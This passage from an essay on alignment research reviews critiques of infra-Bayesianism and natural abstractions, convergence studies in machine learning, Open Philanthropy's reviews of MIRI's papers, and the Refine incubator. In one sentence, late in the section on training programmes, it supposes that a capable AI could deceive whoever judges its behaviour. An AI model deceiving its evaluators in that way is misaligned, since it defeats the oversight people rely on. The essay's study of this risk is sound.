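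Matolcsi's main remaining worry is about good luck. An agent might learn that a hot stove burns, then see the sun come out and find a coin, when none of its hypotheses can explain why Murphy would allow either. It is now doing better than its guarantee requires, so it could touch the stove and still meet the guarantee. He thinks adding a hypothesis that limits average bad luck doesn't solve this, because a limit over any fixed period might be false, and a limit over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis impossible to learn.

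Kosoy replied that an agent sometimes has to explore, as early chemists did when they looked foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it was odd for a guarantee about the stove to fail because of the weather. Kosoy then conceded that the regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent off the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch it only if doing so were a good choice under some plausible hypothesis. She proposed a stricter requirement to rule the behaviour out, found a flaw in it, and tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may never be justified in saying it has learned that the stove always burns. They agree about what the theory currently proves but disagree about whether the gap matters.

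Matolcsi judged the provable guarantees "pretty weak" overall, though he thought the theory might plausibly be getting closer to the goal. In a harsher companion review for newcomers, he wrote that after several years the theory had many definitions and few results that couldn't already be proved about older models of an ideal agent. He found this unsurprising, since basically two people had worked on it. He also wrote that a better theory of rational choice wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon, and he doubted that any mathematics of ideal agents would help in time with AI, since he thought the first dangerous systems would probably be messy collections of heuristics.

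Matolcsi's strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs. Mathematically, such an agent can't give anything a negative value, so it would accept the creation of a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy's best answer was that in a finite universe a hell takes up room that something good could have used. Matolcsi found this unconvincing and called the extension a failed framework. Kosoy had already called the ban on negative values the strongest objection to the extension, and had said every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical position. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren posted a version of the extension intended to remove the restriction.

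Kosoy replied to Matolcsi's broader doubts that working out the mathematics usually makes more progress than philosophical argument, at least while the mathematical understanding is so shallow. According to Matolcsi, she also accepts that there is no strong evidence yet that infra-Bayesianism will prove especially fruitful, and would be happy if someone found something better. The 2024 and 2025 papers have since added regret bounds, but Matolcsi had written that exact bounds didn't matter to the problems he was raising.

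Matolcsi advised newcomers to choose a problem the theory tries to solve, attempt it in their own way, and read Kosoy's work afterwards. If he is right, the questions behind infra-Bayesianism may deserve more researchers even if the theory doesn't.

His technical post has 9 points on LessWrong and the companion review has 109. Readers were willing to reward informed criticism of a respected researcher, but few seem to have looked at the mathematics behind it.

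Some readers rejected the theory after much less study. In the comments on the review, someone who had read part of Larsen's distillation objected to the "Nirvana trick", which the 2020 introduction uses for problems where a predictor knows what the agent will do. Under the trick, the agent gets an enormous reward whenever it does something the predictor didn't expect. Murphy would never allow that reward, so only worlds with a correct predictor remain. The commenter thought this only gave back the assumption that someone had put in. Kosoy answered that a more general version of the theory doesn't need the trick, and that her agents provably learn to do well in many repeated games with such predictors, where ordinary learning agents don't. The commenter replied that their philosophical differences were too large to justify going deeper. Without the distillation, this person would probably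 have stopped reading without telling anyone why.

### Economists had the update rule in 1993

Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice were familiar ideas long before 2020. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credits them to the theory of imprecise probability, which she says is used mostly by decision theorists and economists. The update rule also has a precedent. The 2020 introduction says that Kosoy and Appel could find no good update rule for a set of environments and had to go further. But in a comment on Demski's advertisement, Kosoy wrote that the correct rule "actually does appear in the literature", in a 1993 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs as rankings of actions and used none of Kosoy and Appel's mathematics, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent.

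Kosoy concluded that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along with consequences such as physicalism. Part of that combination has a parallel in a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues. The paper is presented as a study of zero-sum games, but Kosoy pointed out that it can also be read as a regret bound for one of infra-Bayesianism's settings.

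Neither paper is an example of people adopting infra-Bayesianism, since Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote 27 years before the sequence and Tian and colleagues were studying games. But if people with no interest in alignment reached the same mathematics, that is good evidence that it is sound and natural. It also weakens the claim that the mathematics is neglected, because economists and learning theorists have been working on neighbouring problems under other names. Three FTE is a fair count of those who apply it to alignment, but far more people study such mathematics for other reasons.

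This academic work gives little support to the claim that the theory will help make AI systems safe. Matolcsi doubted that future AI systems will resemble ideal agents, and an economist can use worst-case choice to model cautious investors without believing that they will.

The theory has received little outside attention under its own name. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians and physicists, is a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023.

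### Mostly read and not understood

Obscurity within the field can't explain the theory's lack of followers, since hundreds of people voted on posts about it and Demski was trying to hire someone to explain it. Most people who tried to read it seem to have given up before they could judge it. If Kosoy's count of three was right, only about one outsider was qualified to reject the whole theory in early 2023. In the earlier example where one researcher was expected to examine an idea, the lack of followers lowered its chance of being good only from 10% to 7.8%. Matolcsi's reasons are much better evidence than everyone else's silence, and they count against physicalism more than against the basic theory.

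It is harder to tell whether the explanations failed. They overlapped in time, Kosoy was recruiting and mentoring throughout, and there is no similar theory that went unexplained to compare with this one. If the theory still has few followers after ten explanations, that may be because it isn't very promising, or because understanding it takes months of work however well someone writes it up. Gelb's introduction, the only one that Kosoy's group now recommends in place of the original, was less than a year and a half old in October 2026, and a new researcher might need most of that time to learn the theory and produce a result.

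Infra-Bayesianism is also an unusual case. It became known for being difficult, so it probably shows close to the worst effect notation can have. Its author had MIRI's support, two podcast interviews and a paid job advertisement, and most ideas with a single advocate have none of these.

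## Natural abstractions: outside reviews and similar ideas found elsewhere

John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda is easier to follow than infra-Bayesianism, and several outsiders have understood it well enough to judge it. Two detailed reviews appeared in 2023. In 2024, four machine-learning researchers at MIT proposed a similar idea, and academics have been testing their version since.

### Why a gas has a temperature

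In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth says he began with a puzzle about bacteria. Biologists describe *E. coli* as collecting information about nearby sugar, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their scientific models of the cell are just systems of equations, and nobody knows how to derive the cell's goals or its picture of the world from them. Neural networks pose the same problem. Wentworth thinks solving it will require, among other things, a mathematical account of what a concept is.

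His standard example is a sealed box of gas. The molecules collide so often that any error in measuring their positions and velocities soon ruins a forecast of how each will move. After that, only the number of molecules, the volume and the total energy, which fixes the temperature, still help predict the gas's behaviour. A far cleverer being would do no better unless it could simulate every molecule from exact starting figures, so it would need the concept of energy too. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world works like this, and that many different minds therefore settle on the same high-level concepts.

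Wentworth calls information redundant if it can be learned from many separate parts of a system, and he proposes that natural abstractions are made of redundant information. The temperature of a gas in a box is redundant because a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner, whereas finding one molecule's velocity means looking at that molecule. One way to define redundancy exactly is to replace a single molecule's velocity with a random draw from the values that the other molecules make likely, and keep doing this with one molecule after another. Whatever can still be learned about the gas's original state after endless redraws was redundant. Another way is to look for the smallest summary that makes the parts independent of each other. Someone who knows the temperature, for example, learns nothing more about the left side of the box by examining the right.

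According to *Natural abstractions*, the agenda's entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey, the intended use is to find the part of an AI system that works like a goal and replace it with a description of what people want, written in concepts the system already has. That would be much harder if none of the system's concepts corresponded to ours.

### What the reviewers had to reconstruct

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the longer of the two reviews in 2023. Wentworth had developed the theory in small pieces over many posts and had stated most of the definitions and proofs informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a result. The reviewers divided the hypothesis into nine claims and met Wentworth to check that they had understood him. They also wrote the first formal statements and proofs of two theorems that had been public for about a year and a half.

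According to the telephone theorem, information passed along a chain, as in the children's whispering game, is in the long run either lost or kept nearly perfectly. Each step can lose information about the original message but can't recover any, so the amount that remains never rises. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off. Far enough along the chain, each step passes on almost all of what remains.

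The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem applies to a system whose parts have few direct connections. If a short summary of the data contains all the data's information about the system's underlying parameters, most of the system must follow an exponential family distribution, a type that includes the bell curve.

Neither theorem was about redundant information itself. The reviewers found only proof sketches for results about redundant information, and they did not complete them. Wentworth's 2022 progress report had mentioned a proof connecting the second theorem to redundant information. He told the reviewers that this proof was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80% chance the claim was false.

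### The gaps they found

Wentworth had cited the telephone theorem as showing that distant parts of a system affect each other only through a small summary. The reviewers pointed out that the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size. It holds even for a chain that preserves every detail.

The theorems also depend on infinite limits. In the redrawing procedure, each redraw in a gas of a thousand molecules changes the average energy slightly, and after roughly a million redraws the original temperature is lost. It lasts forever only if the gas has infinitely many molecules. The reviewers gave the example of a turning gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but to nobody in another galaxy. Most useful concepts matter at some middle distance, which the theorems don't cover.

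Redundancy can also depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so knowing one's position gives information about the other's. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy would disappear. Wentworth replied that physics gives a strongly preferred description, because influences in our universe are local and mixing variables from distant places makes no sense. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

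Another problem is that the theory measures how much information one thing contains about another but ignores how hard that information is to extract. A well-encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but is useless to someone without the key. Two minds could share an abstraction in Wentworth's sense even if neither could use the other's version. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had spent most of the previous month on this problem.

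The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiments, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim and had started the theoretical work in order to test it. He had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon three times in 2021. He did try a few. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, and one on an image-generating network went well, but he had not written up either.

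### Wentworth's case for sketches

Wentworth conceded that several of his main claims lacked theoretical support, and that he had been "a bit overexcited" about the size of the summaries. He defended his informality by arguing that formal detail is worth adding only when it is the right detail, and said he had written his proofs at the level of precision he expected to survive into the final theory. He thinks academia rewards work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly, and said he could worry about defensible proofs if he ever had all the pieces.

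The reviewers had some sympathy for this, and agreed that polishing a theorem in the wrong setting achieves little. But they hadn't realised that Wentworth saw his results this way, because most of his writing suggested that much of the theory was finished. When they said that most of the work on finite systems still lay ahead, he answered that it had indeed proved harder than he expected.

His policy makes sense for a researcher working alone, but it is a problem for anyone deciding whether to join him, because an outsider can't tell which sketches will hold up. The proof mentioned in the 2022 report did not.

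### A second reviewer reaches the same gap

Nate Soares of MIRI published a review the same year. He had independently come to hope for a theory like this at MIRI some years earlier. He also had an unusual chance to understand Wentworth's version, because flight problems stretched a trip they took together to about 36 hours and he asked questions throughout.

Soares found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". His main example was a theorem about redundant information that works only with infinitely many variables. He constructed a case in which larger and larger finite systems approach a different answer from the one for an infinite system. This was a problem because he had hoped to learn why minds would share a concept like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He also objected that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists,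 which was what he wanted explained. Wentworth agreed, calling this "a great big gap in the current theorems".

Soares had read the other review before publishing his own, and thought it was better, but he had studied the theory the year before. The two reviews are therefore nearly independent evidence that the reliance on infinity was a real flaw, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis. Soares thought the theorem could probably be repaired and was on balance enthusiastic about the direction, though in eleven months he hadn't been hopeful enough to try the repair himself. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it was good that somebody was working on abstractions. Lang also co-wrote a paper on causality between levels of abstraction, which Shallow Review lists under the agenda.

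One of the three reviewers later wrote that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023. One reason for writing the review had been that newcomers were too optimistic about the agenda's progress. The reviewer couldn't tell how much of the decline came from people quietly becoming more pessimistic.

### A theorem for finite systems

Wentworth and David Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents avoids the infinite limit. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the data, as temperature explains how fast molecules move. It is natural if the parts of the system are nearly independent once the latent is known, and each part alone is enough to estimate the latent.

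Suppose Ann and Bob make the same predictions about a box of gas but think about it in different terms, and each uses a natural latent. Given Ann's latent, the left half of the box provides no further information about the right half. But either half is enough to work out Bob's latent. If Bob's latent were still uncertain given Ann's, the left half would reveal it, and so provide further information about the right half. Ann's latent must therefore determine Bob's. The same argument works in the other direction, so each can translate the other's concept.

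This answers part of the 2023 criticism. It doesn't address the encryption problem, since a translation can exist and still be too hard to compute. It also applies only where natural latents exist, and whether trees or human values have one is an empirical question that no theorem of this kind can settle. One philosophical reply to the agenda accepts the mathematics but disputes how widely it applies. It argues that even in physics, a summary depends on choices about which details to ignore, and different observers could choose differently.

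### Is it the world or the minds?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post that grew out of conversations at a fellowship in agent foundations, makes a related objection. Its author thinks that two systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. In one example, two programs play a game on a grid of 36 squares, and each can turn squares black or white. One program scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black centre. Both face pressure to be short, so each will group the squares to save space, the first into "top" and "bottom" and the second into "rim" and "centre". Their abstractions differ, even though their environment is the same, because their goals differ.

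Wentworth replied in the comments that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would be a classic refutation of his hypothesis, but only if the goals require general abilities and the systems acquire them. He says each environment has a distinct set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow system will use only some of them while a highly capable one will use nearly all. He adds that reasoning without them is possible but takes enormously more computation. Another commenter imagined both programs on the same board, where each would have to predict the other's moves and would end up learning the other's concepts.

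The reply makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but today's evidence barely tests it. Defenders can dismiss any pair of systems whose abstractions differ as too narrow until someone specifies how general a system has to be. The post's author made a similar complaint that defenders readily granted that many systems don't share abstractions but didn't count this against the hypothesis.

### The idea in machine-learning terms

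The best evidence that different systems converge comes from people who were not working on Wentworth's theory. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality.

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model treats as most similar, then did the same with the captions and the language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.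 They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the ones that could solve more tasks were more alike.

The theoretical argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is about an idealized world in which each event produces its own unique picture and its own unique sentence. Certain learning methods make the similarity a network assigns to two observations approach the logarithm of a ratio: how often the two occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. In this world, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their matching sentences, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match this perfectly, because each leaves things out. One of the paper's referees pointed out how hard it would be to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech".

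Others quickly took up the hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) used it to predict that if better models represent reality more accurately, and brains represent it in the same way, better models should also resemble brains more. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared space in recordings from different people without relying on those people having seen the same things. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. Other groups have examined video models and biological vision.

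*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that part of the reported agreement between models may come from chance correlations, which multiply as models grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured this effect by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then recording how similar the models still looked. For measures that compare two models' overall maps of the data, this accidental similarity grows with the number of dimensions a model uses. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, so two 30-layer networks have 900 chances to match by accident.

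After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, most of the apparent convergence in the overall maps disappeared. The models still had similar sets of neighbours for each item, even between vision and language, but the distances between those neighbours didn't match. This partly supports Wentworth. If two models both have the concept "dog", one would expect each to group dogs with other dogs, whatever the rest of its map looks like.

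The agreement between models and human brains doesn't settle whether the world or the minds are responsible for it. The models in these comparisons learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce, mostly showing things at a human scale, and people's brains developed in the same surroundings. They could agree because of what they have all been shown. A better test would compare capable systems with different senses and goals, since Wentworth predicts that these would converge and his critics don't.

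### Who counts as working on it

Huh and colleagues trace their idea to Plato, to the view in the philosophy of science that theories are converging on the truth, and to earlier machine-learning papers. They never mention Wentworth in their main text, and they probably reached the idea independently of him. Research on whether separately trained networks learn the same things goes back to at least 2014, before Wentworth's posts.

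Another rediscovery came to light by chance when a physicist described their research to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who noticed the resemblance and sent them the 2023 review. In the comments, the physicist explained that their adviser, Wojciech Zurek, had developed a theory called quantum Darwinism, which explains why the everyday world looks the same to everyone, although quantum mechanics doesn't obviously predict this. Many separate parts of the environment carry a record of an object's ordinary properties. For example, light bouncing off a chair carries information about the chair's position in every direction, so people can see different copies of that information and agree about where the chair is. This is very close to Wentworth's redundancy, but the relevant papers are about wavefunction branches, so a search for "natural abstractions" would miss them.

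The physicist added that the theory faces the same problem over the choice of variables, which several researchers handle by appealing to locality in space. Wentworth's reply to the reviewers on this point was therefore less improvised than it might have seemed. The physicist also suggested that Wentworth could borrow the idea that quantities such as temperature and pressure are useful mainly because one can forecast them without tracking anything else. A reviewer answered that Wentworth was deliberately doing something different.

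The number of people who appear to work on natural abstractions can depend heavily on which related work is counted, as the 2025 survey shows. It estimates the agenda's staff at no more than ten, but its list of eight outputs includes the paper by Huh and colleagues and a 33-author paper on comparing representations in minds and machines. If everyone on those two papers counted as a follower, natural abstractions would be one of the more popular ideas in alignment, but without them it looks like the work of Wentworth, Lorell and a few sympathetic theorists. There is good reason to think that the two papers bear on the same question.

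Both counts are reasonable, because the agenda contains several claims and each has attracted different people. Academics are studying whether networks converge, and their experiments are better than those Wentworth has published. Physicists have studied why redundant records let observers agree. None of the experiments above tests whether redundancy explains which concepts networks share, or whether natural concepts form the distinct set that Wentworth describes. They also don't show how to find an AI system's concept of what people want and make it the system's goal.

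Rediscovering part of an idea supports only that part. The work by Huh and colleagues is evidence for convergence, but the odds that redundancy explains convergence are about the same as they were after the reviews.

So an idea can be well explored while its advocate's version is not, and how much that matters depends on what only that version contains. If the question is just whether AI systems will have recognisable concepts, little is lost, and the 2023 reviewers already thought that experiments on networks were making more progress on it than the theory was. The larger loss is Wentworth's explanation of why networks agree. A researcher who knew why two networks agree could predict when they will stop agreeing, for example in a system much more capable than any so far. Gröger and colleagues' method could help to test Wentworth's explanation. If redundancy causes convergence, networks should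 agree most closely about things that leave traces in many places, and least about things that leave few.

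## When funders paid others to examine or produce such ideas

Chan, Lang, Jenner and Soares examined natural abstractions because the idea interested them. Most ideas with a single advocate don't attract that kind of interest, but a funder can pay people to study them. If paid experts study an idea and still find it unpromising, its advocate can no longer say that nobody had time to examine it.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

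In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI's main research, on agent foundations, belonged to no academic field and would largely have stopped if MIRI had. Open Philanthropy knew of few people who were clearly qualified to judge this research, so it commissioned reviews.

MIRI picked five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour results from newer staff, to learn whether further hires would do valuable work. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that are too laborious to prove or disprove. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi at position 10^100, so a 10% chance that it is a 7 seems reasonable, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1 because the digit is already determined. The fifth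 result was about reflection, meaning how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

The reviewers were seven computer-science professors, a graduate student, and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy asked the academics whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

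Before the reviews went out, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, MIRI's director, to predict them. After the results were in, Soares published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table compares them with the verdicts in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

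| Subject of the paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | Outside reviewers | Advisers, compared with other safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem-proving program | 10% | An important milestone, which about 20 people in the world could have started on at once | "Fairly typical"; "less promising than usual" |
| Logical uncertainty: respecting logical relations between statements | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
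| Logical uncertainty: learning from results that arrive late | 8% | An expert could replicate it in a couple of weeks; a good graduate student could derive it in a day or two | One of the same two low ratings |
| Logical uncertainty: an unfinished draft by Kosoy | 25% | Very mixed (unpublished) | Unpublished |

Kosoy wrote her draft five years before the infra-Bayesianism posts. Soares expected that most reviewers would say they couldn't understand it, and that the few who did understand it would think it was "onto something pretty neat". The mixed reviews fit that prediction, but they could also be mixed because good judges disagreed about the paper.

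Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper on reflection. The advisers thought the total output was about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that solutions would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Since then, the main advances in AI have come from deep learning, which strengthens this objection.

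MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not MIRI had made progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, argued that a technique that really worked would probably have a simple core, which anyone who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found themselves. If he is right, saying that a graduate student could derive a result in two days is not a criticism of it. This is a fair reply to reviewers who judged the work by its difficulty, but not to those who thought the problem didn't matter.

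Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper on late results incorrect. One reviewer found several errors in its proofs but suspected that the authors could fix them with considerable effort, and MIRI published corrections. Soares expected the reflection paper to do worse than two of the others, but it was received best. Advocates may know their own work well and still be poor judges of which parts will hold up under review.

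Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate review of each paper, which made it harder to see how the results fitted together. Soares didn't find either of the published papers on logical uncertainty very interesting on its own. One described a method that respects logic, so that claims that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other described a method that learns from patterns, such as how often a 7 has appeared among the known digits of pi. The simple ways of doing these two things conflicted, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to its fifth result, logical induction. One adviser did notice that this conflict might lead to something more exciting. But MIRI hadn't yet written up logical induction and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

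Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic, perhaps because he understood them better. Another possible explanation is that people who already find MIRI's assumptions plausible are the ones who keep thinking about them. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and for the time its staff had spent on the review, so the size of the grant doesn't reliably show what Open Philanthropy thought of the research.

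In a reply on its website, MIRI called the criticisms reasonable, and said that some of the disagreements would take longer conversations to resolve.

### One enthusiast among lukewarm reviewers

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom other researchers in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It added that it would not generally make such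 a grant because of one review. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach, because it had funded other groups by then.

Giving one enthusiast so much weight can be reasonable, just as one follower of an idea can outweigh several refusals. Suppose that research worth pursuing impresses a reviewer 20% of the time, as Soares predicted for one of his papers, and that research not worth pursuing does so 5% of the time (an invented figure). An enthusiastic review then multiplies the odds that the research is worth pursuing by four, and a lukewarm one multiplies the odds by 0.84. It therefore takes about eight independent lukewarm reviews to cancel one enthusiastic one.

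But the funder has to count everyone it asked. If it asks twenty people about research that isn't worth pursuing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. One enthusiast and twelve lukewarm reviewers would cut the odds that the research is worth pursuing by about half. Open Philanthropy ended up in roughly that position, still sceptical but unwilling to write the research off. The earlier reviews were mostly of other papers, so they should count for less against logical induction. The lukewarm reviewers may also share a bias against novelty, like the one Boudreau and colleagues found among medical evaluators.

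A funder can best use an enthusiastic reviewer by finding out what they saw that the others missed. Open Philanthropy's announcement gives neither the reviewer's name nor their arguments, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer was enthusiastic about the mathematics or about its use in making AI safe. In the 2016 reviews, one adviser added a note after talking to the others. The adviser had learned of a connection between logical uncertainty and AI systems behaving badly in unfamiliar conditions, and thought it worthwhile for someone to explore the approach. The adviser still rated the paper low because it added little to what was already known. The note was more useful to the funder than another score would have been, because it separated the merit of the problem from the merit of one attempt to solve it.

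Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a further $2,652,500 in support for MIRI over two years. The sceptical advisers could take MIRI's later turn to policy work as confirmation of their doubts, but an organisation that expects dangerous AI soon may also drop good research because it has no time to finish it.

### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

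In 2022 Adam Shimi, who had written the first distillation of infra-Bayesianism, set up a paid three-month programme to produce new alignment ideas. The programme, called Refine, was based at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Other programmes mostly placed newcomers under established researchers, but Shimi wanted more people like Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes, each with a radically different agenda.

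In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi discusses why so few people start their own agendas. Some wrongly believe they must first master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. Those who do start get almost no feedback, because even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum and newcomers usually don't know anyone they could ask.

Refine's five participants were to spend a month studying the alignment problem and existing approaches, then two months inventing and testing ideas, until each had one worth another six months' work. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), written a few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still working out an idea, another had found a neglected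 way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment.

Shimi saw benefits too. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is good evidence that Refine trained people well, but it doesn't show that the programme can produce new agendas.

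Five people are too few to show that it can't, either. Even if each participant had a 10% chance of starting a radically new agenda, which would be impressive after three months, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Shimi's deadline was also very early. Kosoy and Wentworth developed their theories over years, and a participant's unusual idea might not have looked like an agenda by November 2022.

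Shimi blamed his selection of participants more than the participants. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants had similar backgrounds and there was no chance of getting, say, a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas, change their minds and put up with the difficulties of working alone. During the programme, he mostly discussed his own frameworks and commented on ideas. He later thought participants should have started with a tour of existing research and spent more time looking for holes in accounts of the alignment problem.

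Refine doesn't seem to have solved the problem of getting feedback from outside the programme. Readers showed more interest in the programme than in the ideas it produced. In the Alignment Forum's *Refine* list of posts, Shimi's announcement has 45 points and his retrospective has 51, with four comments each. Three posts by participants, two on technical proposals and one on treating AI safety as an engineering problem, have 17 or 18 points and no comments.

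### Should training programmes reward originality?

Shimi came to doubt that creating new agendas was the right goal, because he thought it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. That might make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but he had a plan and thought other people were better at training researchers. Conjecture planned no further groups.

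When MATS discussed its curriculum with readers in 2023, one critic argued that the field should develop at most five to seven conceptual approaches, because researchers and time are short. The critic thought three or four sound approaches would cover nearly everything people value, and that AI developers are more likely to use approaches that already have momentum. A director of MATS replied that the programme tries to combine broad reading, technical depth and careful thinking about research strategy, rather than maximise originality. But the director saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new paradigm, and the critic conceded about a 10% chance that the existing approaches would not be enough.

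They disagreed less than it seems, since a 10% chance is easily enough to justify some research on unusual ideas. The critic's case for stopping at a handful of approaches also assumes that those approaches have different weaknesses. They might all fail for the same reason, for example because a capable AI could deceive whoever judges its behaviour. In that case, another approach of the same kind would add little, and a strange one that avoided the problem could be far more valuable. This doesn't mean newcomers should look for such an approach. Refine's results suggest that three months isn't long enough, though they come from only five people.

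### What open calls can find

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran an open call for AI safety research, in which anyone could apply for a share of an announced sum. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* reports that Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that the available $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy later judged that Lempel's work on the budgets had probably preserved some value in about ten projects, and that its advisers had passed on applicants' confusion about the rules. Neither benefit shows whether the unusual proposals did worse than the conventional ones.

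One of the institute's grants supported Ramana Kumar in continuing the research from the reflection paper he had written with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein. Kumar was probably one of the twenty or so people whom the outside reviewer thought capable of starting it. By September 2016, Soares was reporting that progress was slow because the theorem-proving program needed more development. A paid reviewer could have praised the idea without discovering this problem.

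More recent calls have offered more money. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with about £15 million. These totals don't show how lone advocates fared. Such calls usually list the topics the funder wants to support, which helps advocates whose ideas fit a listed topic and may discourage others. Applicants also have to explain their ideas in a few pages, which is hard for anyone whose theory needs its own notation.

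An open call can show whether anyone besides the advocate would work on an idea if paid. This matters for the sceptical argument, because researchers may ignore an idea they like if they can't get a salary for pursuing it. If a funder offered money for work on a neglected theory and only its author applied, lack of funding would no longer explain why nobody else works on it. But applicants need to know the theory, so if it takes months to learn, the funder would have to pay people to study it before asking for proposals, as Demski's job advertisement offered to do for infra-Bayesianism.

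A funder with a few million dollars could combine these methods by paying one person to study an idea for a month, then offering a grant to anyone outside the advocate's group to extend it. At almost no cost, it could also check its files from past calls to see how many applicants wanted to work on somebody else's neglected idea, how reviewers scored them, and which of the rejected applicants carried on anyway.

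## How much research effort such an idea deserves

A funder deciding whether to pay for such a study has to judge how much of the field's time an unproven idea is worth. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined a ruler who assigns scientists to rival methods and wants the community to find the answer. If every scientist picks the method most likely to succeed, each makes a sensible choice, but the community may be less likely to find the answer than if some had picked another method.

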